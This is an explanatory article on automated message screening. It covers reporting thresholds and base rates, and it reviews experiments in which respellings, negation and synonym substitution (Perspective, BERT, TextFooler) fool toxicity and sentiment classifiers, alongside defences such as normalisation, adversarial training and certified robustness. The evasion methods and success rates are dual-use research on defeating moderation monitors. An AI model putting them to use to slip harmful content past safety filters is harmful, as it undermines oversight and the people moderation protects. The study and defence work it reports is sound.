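Whoever sets the threshold may also have reasons to send reviewers too many alerts. In many systems, one organisation screens the material and another investigates, and the screener is blamed for misses. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled this for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government and face fines if they fail to report money laundering.

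In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and get a signal that is either high (probably laundering) or low (probably legitimate). The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, but never for reporting a harmless customer.

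The bank reports everything, even low-signal transactions, when the fine it expects exceeds the cost of a report. The expected fine is *qIF*, where *q* is the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government would uncover it and *F* is the fine. If *q* is one in 1,000, *I* is one in ten and a report costs $50, any fine above $500,000 makes it cheaper to report every customer than to use judgement.

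Very low fines don't work either, because the bank then saves money by not monitoring and reports nobody. Some fines in between can lead it to monitor and report only the suspicious transactions, provided that reports cost enough relative to monitoring. As fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started, since a government that receives a report on every transaction knows no more than one that receives none. Takáts concluded that governments should lower excessive fines and might charge banks a fee for each report, since every report makes the others less informative. He also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and each dollar of fine will influence the bank more.

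The American figures fit the model. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The US agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported regardless of suspicion. These figures don't prove the model, because prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and nobody knows how much laundering there was to find.

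*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), however, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led them to file more reports, and not just more low-quality ones. This contradicts the view that pressure always produces low-quality reports. The finding can still fit Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point, because the Italian banks may not have reached that point.

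The model depends on the report being only a yes or no. If a bank could credibly tell the government how suspicious it was, reporting too much would do less damage, because investigators could start with the worst cases. The model also depends on who gets blamed. A school or platform that passes alerts to the police is in much the same position as the bank if it is blamed for a missed threat but faces no penalty for a false alarm. The police have a different problem. As the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has argued about mass surveillance, when one of the many people a system has flagged later turns out to be a real threat, everyone will notice that the government had flagged him. Overload makes that more likely, because it leaves more people in the queue whom nobody has had time to look at.

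### Ranking, combined signals and second checks

Critics of mass screening have often used the base-rate argument as if it were conclusive. In 2003 a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned the US Senate that a proposed counter-terrorism system could wrongly identify 3 million people a year if it checked everyone in the country each month and was right 99.9% of the time.

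Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, replied that such calculations describe a system nobody competent would build. They argued that the program would mostly flag the same people by mistake each month, not new ones, so the figure of 3 million could be up to ten times too high. Messages repeat too, and a newsletter that sets off an alert every morning needs only one review and an entry on a list of exceptions. More importantly, Jensen and colleagues objected to three simplifications: that the program judges each record in isolation, answers only yes or no, and gets only one attempt.

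Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, made a similar case to the US Senate. He accepted that a single test with 99.9% accuracy would flag about 300,000 innocent Americans along with 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists. He argued that in a real system, those people would only go on to a second, more careful test.

The arithmetic supports him, provided the second automatic check uses new information, such as the rest of the conversation or who sent the message. The loose setting flags 90 targets and 100,000 harmless messages. Suppose every alert then goes through a second check that also has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, 81 targets and 1,000 harmless messages remain, and the reviewers find 75 targets, compared with 57 under the strict setting. But if the second check relies on much the same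 words as the first, it will tend to make the same mistakes. If it passed half of the false alarms, 50,000 would remain and the reviewers would find fewer than two targets.

Jensen and colleagues used a simulation to test the value of information about people's links. They created 5,000 people in groups of five and made everyone in 2% of the groups a target. Each person had links to four others, on average two of them in the same group. A first program gave everyone a noisy score. A second averaged each person's score with their contacts' scores, so low-scoring contacts usually brought down an innocent person's score if it was high by chance. The second program did better at every threshold. In another version, the program collected links only for the 2% of people with the highest scores, and then for their contacts. Accuracy was lower than with all the links but still moderately high, and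 the program needed complete records on only about a tenth of the population.

The simulation shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work on real messages. Its base rate was 2%, 2,000 times that of the example with 10 million messages. For most of their comparisons, Jensen and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which averages over all false positive rates, including many that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could check when targets are rare. They acknowledged that averaging hardly helps against someone who acts alone, and that people who know about the system can avoid leaving links. They also noted that averaging can make things worse if the first program makes the same mistake about a whole group of friends, as a word filter might if they share slang.

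Taipale thought that evasion could itself expose people. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, he told the senators, British forces who set up a roadblock would also watch the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid it. A zero in the middle of a word is a similar sign that a program can easily detect. But many respellings are playful or habitual, and if one harmless message in 1,000 contains a respelling, flagging them all adds 10,000 false alarms a day. Respellings are more useful for deciding which existing alerts to read first, and they don't help when the code is an ordinary word such as "accountant".

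## Experiments with altered spelling

The earlier example assumed that a respelled message gets past the program. In experiments on real classifiers, the share that gets through has ranged from about one in seven to nearly all. That share depends a lot on whether the writer, or a program working for the writer, can see the classifier's score and keep trying new spellings until it drops.

### Why one letter matters

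A classifier that works with tokens has no direct way to detect that "idiiot" resembles "idiot", because it does not compare spellings. Its vocabulary comes from a separate program, the tokeniser. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the tokeniser starts from single characters, joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several. Even a misspelling can get its own token if enough people make it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "teh", which is common on the web but rare in edited text.

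The classifier uses each token's number to look up a list of values learned in training. The values for "assembly" reflect the many sentences in which the word appeared. *LiteToken* (2026) reports that adding a third s can split the word into "ass" and "sembly". Some models have learned little about "sembly" because it is so rare, while "ass" is common but has the wrong meaning. A typo could therefore make a harmless word look rude as well as hide an insult. A classifier can learn that a particular set of fragments stands for "idiot", but only if they appear together often enough in its labelled examples.

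To measure how much the tokeniser matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. They gave the models easy questions, such as the capital of France, and then altered versions that native speakers had written. A model that read single bytes, which are single letters in plain English text, lost much less accuracy on the altered questions than models with standard tokenisers. All 14 had trouble with letters in unusual Unicode styles.

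### Perspective and the word "not"

Perspective is a toxicity classifier that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw opened to outside developers in 2017. Its makers trained it on millions of comments, each rated by a panel of ten people. That February, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive comments from the demonstration website and altered the insulting words by hand. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or put dots or spaces inside a word to see how the score changed.

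A comment about climate change that ended with "you're an idiot" scored 84%, but it scored 20% when "idiot" was spelled "idiiot". Changing "stupid" to "stuipd" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%.

They also added "not" to the original comments. The climate comment still scored 73% when it ended with "you're not an idiot", and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. Across all nine comments, the respelled insults scored between 2% and 20%, and the negated ones between 65% and 84%. With a threshold of 50%, Perspective would have missed every respelled insult and flagged every negated one. A threshold low enough to catch any of the respelled insults would also have flagged most misspelled or random words, which Perspective scored at 34%.

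Nine comments are too few to give a reliable rate, and Hosseini and colleagues found that Perspective performed somewhat better on random misspellings. But a respelling that worked in one comment was likely to work in others, so writers could share a list of them instead of testing every message.

The scores suggest that Perspective's ratings depended more on the words in a sentence than on its meaning. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found the same pattern six years later. They wrote their test sentences to provoke mistakes, and Perspective rated all 18 of the harmless sentences with swear words as toxic. It gave "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" a toxicity score of 67%.

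In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) repeated the negation test on a larger scale. Perspective still gave the climate comment a toxicity score of 80% when it said "not an idiot". They then inserted "not" before the most toxic words in two sets of comments, 800 in all, and Perspective labelled only about one comment in each set as harmless. To correct this, they wrote a program that finds the phrase after "not". If Perspective scores that phrase as toxic, the program replaces its score *s* with 1 − *s* before combining it with the scores for the rest of the comment. The two best versions labelled 82% to 87% of the comments as harmless.

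Those percentages overstate how well the remedy works, because every comment in the two sets counted as harmless and a program that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how many real insults containing "not" would now get through. The scores may also be older than the paper, which cites web pages last visited in April 2022.

Perspective API will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Nobody will be able to repeat these tests after that date.

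### The most damaging typo

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used a program instead of manual trial and error to find misspellings that change a classifier's output. They trained BERT to label film reviews as positive or negative, then had the program make one small edit to a review: swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The program did not edit short words or the first and last letters of longer ones, because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are jumbled. It tried every permitted edit until the label changed or none were left.

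BERT labelled 90.3% of the reviews correctly before the edits and 45.8% afterwards. The program had changed the label on 49% of the reviews that BERT had got right, a figure known as the attack success rate. With two edits, accuracy fell to 24.6%. In one case, changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" made the classifier label praise for a film as negative. Human readers still saw the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that the classifier had mislabelled. Researchers call such a change an adversarial substitution, because it alters the classifier's output but not the meaning for readers.

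An older type of classifier, which looks up whole words, was less accurate than BERT on clean reviews (79.2%) but more accurate after one edit (58.6%). It treats every spelling it doesn't know as the same "unknown word", so "beuatiful" and "beautifl" have the same effect on it. BERT breaks them into different pieces, and each new combination gives the search another chance to find one that makes BERT misclassify the review. Pruthi and colleagues found that a classifier reading single letters was also very vulnerable, for the same reason.

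This result seems to contradict the finding that a model reading bytes copes better with misspellings, but Altıntaş and colleagues used fixed alterations, while Pruthi and colleagues searched for the most damaging one. A classifier can handle most misspellings of a word and still fail on the few that a search will find. The models also differed. The letter-reading classifier was small and got only 70.3% right even on clean reviews.

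### Misspellings without a search

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 3,728 short test sentences, some hateful and some harmless. The researchers chose what to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate. Five of the 29 tests use altered spelling, but the researchers did not search for the most damaging version. This is closer to how most people post comments, since they do not try hundreds of spellings first. The table shows the percentage of sentences labelled correctly by Perspective and two versions of BERT, which differ only in the tweets they were trained on.

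| Kind of sentence | Perspective | BERT, first set | BERT, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred, ordinary spelling | 98.6 | 88.6 | 90.7 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 88.7 | 69.9 | 58.6 |
| Letters missing | 74.3 | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| Spaces between words missing | 80.1 | 68.1 | 51.1 |
| Spaces added inside words | 74.0 | 43.9 | 37.6 |
| Leetspeak | 68.2 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| Harmless sentences that negate hatred | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 |

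Perspective caught most of the respelled sentences, though it missed about a third of those written in leetspeak. It did far worse on the harmless sentences in the last row, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die. It also flagged more than 80% of the sentences that quoted or referred to hatred in order to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless sentences to resemble hateful ones, so these figures are not false positive rates for everyday text. But they do show the kinds of people such a filter would flag by mistake, including those who defend the group under attack.

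Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, studied respellings that people had used. They gave each word in about 18 million texts a code for its sound, then grouped words that had the same code and differed by only a few characters, such as "republikan" and "republican", or "dirrrty" and "dirty". This produced more than 600,000 altered spellings. When they applied the method to a list of offensive words, 56% of the resulting spellings also appeared in a separate collection of news comments, compared with 7% of those from TextBugger, an earlier program that generates typos.

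Le and colleagues then tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. It caught 95% of them unaltered, and 82% after the researchers replaced half of each comment with randomly chosen respellings from their collection. When a program instead picked the most damaging respellings from both the collection and TextBugger's typos, Perspective caught 12%. The researchers call these figures precision, but every comment in the sample was toxic, so they must be recall. When a program chose among the collected respellings to attack Google's commercial sentiment classifier, 80% of the attacks succeeded.

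The right figure for a monitoring authority depends on whether writers can find out what the filter catches. Someone who sends a single message and never learns whether it set off an alert is closer to the random case. A spammer with a test account, or a user whose posts vanish within seconds, can search for a spelling that gets through. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking people who fail the filter several times, which would slow the search but not stop anyone from copying a respelling that already works.

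### Repairing the text before classification

Normalisation works very well against alterations that follow a simple rule. In experiments by Le and colleagues, a program that only added accents to letters fooled RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, almost every time. Once they stripped the accents, its success rate fell to between 5% and 17%. Another program relied on lookalike characters, and converting these back cut its success rate from 38–68% to 6% or less.

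Removing accents causes false matches in languages where accents carry meaning. The Spanish word "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus), so a filter that listed "ano" would flag New Year greetings. Ignoring capital letters causes the opposite problem, missed insults. It turns "democRATs" into an ordinary word that the classifier knows, but removes the capitals that mark the insult.

Respellings that people actually use are harder to undo than machine-generated ones. Le and colleagues added a spelling corrector to both kinds of normalisation, and the respellings they had collected still fooled classifiers 74% of the time on average. The corrector lowered the rate by only 7.5 percentage points, about half as much as for the program TextBugger. Such correctors handle common typos and look for words a few letters away, but people also repeat letters as often as they like and respell words by sound.

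A spelling corrector can also turn a harmless word into an insult. The surname Moran is one letter away from "moron", and a corrector that doesn't have the name in its dictionary may change it to the insult. Hosseini and colleagues warned in 2017 that spell checking might catch many altered insults but could increase false alarms.

Pruthi and colleagues built a spelling corrector that predicts the intended word from the surrounding words and the letters typed. It uses the first letter, the last letter, and the letters between them, ignoring the order of those in between. If it can't recognise a word, it can leave it unchanged, pass it to a second program with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a". With the neutral-word option, the corrector raised BERT's accuracy after one damaging edit from 45.8% to 75%, compared with 67% for an ordinary spell checker.

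The second program made the corrector better at recovering words, but the neutral word protected BERT better. Replacing every unrecognised spelling with "a" leaves fewer different inputs for the search to try. It also deletes information. In a separate test, where BERT had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89% to 84% because the corrector had changed correctly spelled names. If a monitor used this method and the corrector didn't know a newly coined word such as "covidiot", the word would never reach the classifier.

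### Changing the classifier

Google responded by dropping the fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that reads bytes and learns how to group them. At each position it assigns weights to blocks of one to four bytes, so it doesn't have to use a rare token for an unusual spelling.

Lees and colleagues tested the new classifier by replacing letters at random with lookalike characters, at rates from 0% to 50%. At a rate of 30%, a six-letter word has a 12% chance of staying intact. All the classifiers got worse as the rate rose, but the new one beat the others at every rate above zero. The researchers acknowledge that they did not intend the test as a realistic sample of what people write. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (100 is perfect, 50 is no better than chance), so their scores don't show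 how many false alarms an operator would get.

When Google launched the new classifier in December 2021, it served only ten newly added languages. English comments still went to the older models, so the launch did not change how English misspellings such as "idiiot" were handled.

Operators can also train a classifier on altered text. Lees and colleagues trained theirs on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, and it then scored 86 on comments altered in the same way, as good as its earlier result on clean text. Le and colleagues trained BERT on respellings from a separate set of 34 million news comments. Attacks using their own collection of respellings then succeeded 30% to 41% of the time, down from 71% to 82%, but adding TextBugger's typos raised the success rate to 72% on toxic comments. When Pruthi and colleagues tried this kind of training, accuracy after one edit rose only from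 45.8% to 47%, because what BERT had learned about one misspelled word did not carry over to others.

The results differ partly because Lees and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of alteration, whereas Pruthi and colleagues searched for new weaknesses after training. Hosseini and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word.

Another approach is to vary how the tokeniser splits words during training, so that the model learns to process them in pieces. This doesn't require guessing in advance which misspellings people will use. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), the method raised a small model's accuracy on questions with keyboard typos from 29% to 41%, while its overall accuracy on the same set of questions fell from 37.5% to 36.2%.

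If a classifier is trained on altered text that is mostly abusive, it can learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse and wrongly flag dialect, foreign names and ordinary typos. Operators can reduce this risk by altering harmless examples too. Alexiou and Mertoguno noticed that Perspective gave high scores to words with unknown roots. HateCheck would not reveal this fault, because all its misspelled sentences are hateful and a classifier that flagged every misspelling would pass all five spelling tests.

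### Large language models

Large language models now have very little trouble with ordinary respellings. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that in earlier comparisons OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was the most robust model and coped with misspellings almost as well as people do. One of those comparisons was about translation, so this is only indirect evidence about moderation. However, the best current models are far more capable than GPT-4. Their training data includes huge numbers of misspellings, and they can use the rest of the sentence to work out a misspelled word.

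Other disguises still work. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), Yang, Malloy and colleagues produced harmful messages that people recognised more than 86% of the time, while 13 moderation systems detected fewer than 1% of them.

A large language model that only checks messages a simpler filter has already flagged can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch the respelled messages that the filter missed. In the earlier example with 10 million messages a day, a large model could help reviewers find the 30 targets still in the queue sooner. It would have to process nearly all the other messages too to find the 30 that escaped through respelling.

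## Experiments with substituted words

A writer can also replace words with near-synonyms instead of changing their spelling. Normalisation and spelling correctors can't undo this, because every word is in the dictionary. Unlike a coded term, a near-synonym needs no prior agreement between writer and reader. Researchers have mostly tested this method on sentiment classifiers, using film and restaurant reviews.

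### A definition

Take a text *X* made up of the words *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and a classifier *f* that gives it the correct label *y*. Each word *xᵢ* has a set *S*(*xᵢ*) of allowed replacements, which includes *xᵢ* itself so that the writer can leave it unchanged. A new text *X*′ is an adversarial word substitution if it meets three conditions:

- Every word of *X*′ comes from the set for the word it replaces.
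- The classifier gets the new text wrong, so *f*(*X*′) ≠ *y*.
- Readers take *X*′ to mean the same as *X*.

A program can check the first two conditions, but only people can check the third. Most experiments replace that third condition with a minimum similarity score, which another program calculates.

Each word that can be substituted multiplies the number of possible texts, just as each letter that can be changed multiplies the number of respellings. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the possible versions of reviews from the film website IMDb and found a median of 10³¹ per review. That is too many to try one by one, so an attacker has to search among them, and a defender who wants a guarantee needs a method that covers them all without listing them.

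### TextFooler

The best-known search program is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues built to test classifiers (*Is BERT Really Robust?*, 2019). It has no access to a classifier's weights, but it can submit unlimited texts and receive their scores.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "She has a juicy role" a 90% chance of being positive. With invented scores, the search would go like this:

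1. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to see how much it matters. The score falls to 55% without "juicy" and to 86% without "role", so the program starts with "juicy". It ignores function words such as "a".
2. It collects up to 50 near-synonyms of "juicy" by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. It keeps those that are the same part of speech, including "succulent" and "fecund".
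3. It tries each one in the sentence, discards any that change the sentence too much according to the similarity score, and looks at the classifier's output for the rest. "Succulent role" scores 70% and "fecund role" 40%.

At 40% the label flips to negative, so the program stops. If several words had flipped the label, it would have chosen the one that kept the sentence most similar to the original. If none had, it would have kept the word that lowered the score most and moved on to "role".

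"Fecund" means fertile, so a reader may work out that the role is rich, but few people would write the phrase. Some real substitutions read better. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a reviewer complains that the characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The sentence still made the same complaint, but the classifier gave it a different label.

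TextFooler sharply reduced the accuracy of the classifiers of the time. BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, although TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words on average. BERT's accuracy also fell from 97.0% to 6.6% on reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, and from 86.0% to 11.5% on single sentences from film reviews. The accuracy of two older types of classifier fell to 3.1% or less on all three datasets.

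These results depended on feedback from the classifier being attacked. TextFooler submitted an average of 1,134 texts to BERT for each IMDb review. When Jin and colleagues made TextFooler replace words at random instead of starting with the influential ones, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the single sentences correctly. Altered IMDb reviews that fooled one classifier were much less effective against the other two, which labelled 75% to 90% of them correctly.

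In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) fooled BERT on more than 89% of IMDb reviews with their own search program, which changed 4.5 words on average. They then estimated what share of all the versions of a review allowed by their substitution rules BERT would label correctly. There are too many versions to test them all, but about 740 random ones are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. For more than 90% of the reviews, BERT labeled over 90% of the random versions correctly. Most reviews therefore have a version that fools BERT, but a writer who picks synonyms without seeing the classifier's score is unlikely to find one.

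Jin and colleagues also attacked classifiers that detect fake news, and found it easy to make real articles look fake but much harder to make fake ones look real. A writer trying to get past a filter needs the harder change, so success rates that combine both directions can overstate the danger to a monitoring authority.

### Whether the meaning survives

Jin and colleagues asked human judges to check 100 of the altered film-review sentences. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. The judges also rated each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91.

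Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought that asking people whether two sentences were similar was too easy a test, because sentences that differ by a word or two look similar even if they mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and argued that a valid substitution should score at least 4. TextFooler's substitutions averaged 3.28. An earlier program's substitutions averaged 2.70. They call this program the genetic attack because it repeatedly combines and alters its best attempts.

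Some substitutions obviously fail to preserve meaning or grammar. TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that changes its label from positive to negative after that edit is arguably correct. "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", which keeps some of the meaning but is no longer grammatical. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original text in 50% of TextFooler's versions and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered sentences correctly told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

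Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity for words and for whole sentences to levels that matched human judgement, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows how these stricter rules affected the attack success rate against BERT and the average rating for preserved meaning.

| Reviews | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning, original rules | Meaning, stricter rules |
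|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences about films | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Most of TextFooler's success therefore came from substitutions that readers didn't accept as equivalent. Under the stricter rules, the genetic attack's more thorough search method submitted over 160 times as many texts as TextFooler's but succeeded only slightly more often, on 12.0% of the single sentences.

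The objection is strong, but some valid substitutions still change a classifier's label. Under the stricter rules, BERT changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films". In an example from Jia and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled a review as negative when the writer had "finally found a movie worse than" some other film, but labelled it as positive when "found" became "discovered".

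Writers don't always need to meet such a high standard. Morris and colleagues point out that the right rules depend on the situation, and that people who share an illegal copy of a document don't care if it has visibly been altered. Someone posting an insult may not care about grammar either, but removing only the grammar check raised the success rate by about one percentage point or less. A writer's gain depends mainly on how loose a synonym readers will tolerate. Removing only the word-similarity rule raised the success rate to 87.1% for IMDb, 74.6% for Yelp and 52.9% for the single sentences.

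### People against programs

People might find good substitutions where programs struggle, since they know what words mean. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), for which 43 paid online workers altered 170 IMDb reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. A web page highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and showed the classifier's new score after every change. The classifier, a version of RoBERTa, was 93.8% accurate on unaltered reviews. The workers had to make at least 15 attempts at each review.

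Mozes and colleagues ran four programs on the same reviews and asked other people to rate the results. The table shows how many reviews the classifier got wrong, how many of those kept their original sentiment according to the raters, and the average number of texts submitted for each review that met both conditions.

| Who chose the words | Classifier wrong | Sentiment kept | Texts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
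| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the first two columns suggests that people both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment in roughly 28% of reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler. In most comparisons, the human and machine versions did not differ significantly in how natural raters found them. People introduced fewer grammatical errors than most of the programs.

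The workers' main advantage was that they needed far fewer attempts than programs did, but the comparison is skewed in their favor. To highlight the influential words, the web page first had to test the effect of replacing each word in the review. Mozes and colleagues left those tests out of the workers' count, though a program's count has to include them. The workers were also slow, taking nearly two hours on average for four reviews.

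TextFooler's 93% and the low ratings that Morris and colleagues collected seem contradictory because the two teams asked different questions. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the sentence's meaning. Raters still gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment score, probably because the rest of it made the writer's opinion clear. A one-line threat has no other text to make the writer's meaning clear if a substitution reverses it.

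Allowing only one-for-one replacements also makes the task harder than it is in real life. When the workers could write a misleading review from scratch in a practice round, they fooled the classifier about 80% of the time. Someone who can't find a synonym for "idiot" can rephrase the whole sentence, for example by saying that the referee has nothing between the ears.

### Training on substitutions

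As with misspellings, operators can train the classifier on altered texts, a method called adversarial training. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's output to BERT's training data and attacked the retrained model. Accuracy under attack on the single sentences rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues tried the same thing and found no significant improvement.

Another form of adversarial training works on the word vectors. At each step, the training program shifts the vectors in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to give the right label anyway. The shifted vectors needn't correspond to real words, so the defender doesn't have to guess which synonyms an attacker will use.

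*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences under the same conditions. The attacker could change no more than 10% of the words in an IMDb review, and the defenders couldn't see the attacker's synonym list. Under TextFooler's attack, ordinary BERT classified 10.3% of the reviews correctly. Adding altered texts to the training data raised this to 19.0%. The best method, a version of vector training that allowed larger shifts, reached 45.3% and also raised accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.1% to 93.2%. Li and colleagues had designed this method themselves. The attack still succeeded on 51% of the reviews that the classifier had got right before they were altered.

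Defences that rely on a synonym list look much better when the attacker uses the same list. Li and colleagues tested three such defences against TextFooler on a set of news articles. Accuracy under attack was 39% to 47% when the defences used the attacker's list, and 28% to 32% when they used a different one. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021), which introduced one of the three, reported 79.0% accuracy under attack on IMDb reviews, compared with 1.0% for an undefended classifier. When Li and colleagues tested the same defence on IMDb, accuracy was 19.4%. Their test used a different classifier and attack program as well as a different list, so the list does not explain the whole difference.

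An operator can also make an attacker's search harder by revealing less information. One defence makes many copies of a text with random synonyms, classifies them all and combines the results. When Li and colleagues averaged the copies' scores, accuracy under TextFooler's attack on the news articles was 31.8%. When they counted each copy's label as a vote instead, it was 78.6%. Changing one word rarely altered the vote, so TextFooler couldn't identify which words mattered. Li and colleagues warned that the result may reflect TextFooler's limits more than the defence's strength, because an attack designed for classifiers that reveal only a label might do better.

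### A guarantee for a fixed list

Defenders who test against known attacks never know whether a better attack exists. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a proof that, for a particular text, no combination of replacements from a fixed list can change the classifier's label.

For a classifier that adds up word scores, the proof is short. The simple toxicity classifier described earlier starts every text at −1, adds 3 for "idiot" and flags a text if the resulting score is above 0.7, which requires a total of about 0.85. Suppose the list allows these replacements in "The referee is an idiot", with these invented values:

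| Word | Allowed replacements and what each adds |
|---|---|
| referee | referee 0, umpire −0.1, official −0.2 |
| idiot | idiot 3, imbecile 2.6, ignoramus 2.1 |

The sentence has nine versions. To find the one most likely to escape, the defender takes the lowest value in each row, which gives −1 − 0.2 + 2.1 = 0.9, or a score of 0.71. That is still above the threshold, so the classifier flags all nine. The defender had to find only two minimums, and a review with 10³¹ versions would need one minimum per word.

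The proof is harder for BERT and similar models because they don't simply add up word scores. Jia and colleagues represented the allowed replacements for each word as a box, the smallest range of values that contains all their vectors. They then used these boxes to calculate the highest and lowest values that each layer of the classifier could produce, up to the final score. If even the worst final score gives the right label, the text is certified. The boxes include combinations of values that no real word produces, so the method can fail to certify a safe text.

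Training the classifier to keep these ranges narrow made it much more resistant to word substitutions. On IMDb reviews, Jia and colleagues' best classifier was certified to be correct on 74.2% of reviews, and it classified 75.0% correctly under the genetic attack. With ordinary training, the same type of classifier scored 0.1% and 7.9%. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. If the error rate on harmless messages rose by the same 8 percentage points, the service that screens 10 million messages a day would get about 800,000 more false alarms daily.

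Jia and colleagues tried treating synonyms as the same word, as normalisation does with different spellings. They grouped every word with its synonyms, their synonyms and so on. Out of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The box method doesn't work for large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too wide to be useful for BERT. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) avoided this problem by classifying many randomly altered copies of a text and choosing the most common label, which requires no access to the model's internals. Replacing a word with a synonym changes only some of the possible copies, because the two words share many of their synonyms. Ye and colleagues used that overlap to calculate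 *q*, the most that any label's share of the copies can change.

A text gets a certificate if the winning label leads by more than 2*q*, since the winner could lose *q* and the runner-up could gain *q*. If 95% of the copies vote positive and 5% negative, the lead is 0.9 and the certificate holds as long as *q* is below 0.45. The program estimates the votes from a sample, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDb reviews with BERT. Without the defence, BERT classified only 20.1% correctly under TextFooler's attack.

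These guarantees cover only words on the list. Suppose some football fans agree to call a bad referee an "umbrella". "The referee is an umbrella" adds nothing to the starting value of −1, so it scores 0.27 and passes. The certificate for "The referee is an idiot" is still valid, because "umbrella" was never an allowed replacement.

The operator could add "umbrella" to the list, but the lowest total would then be −1.2 and the certificate would fail. To restore it, the classifier would have to add about 2.05 for "umbrella". The program would then flag "I left an umbrella on the bus", which would score 0.74. Certifying a coded term therefore causes the same false alarms as listing it in a keyword filter, unless the classifier can use the context to tell the two meanings apart.

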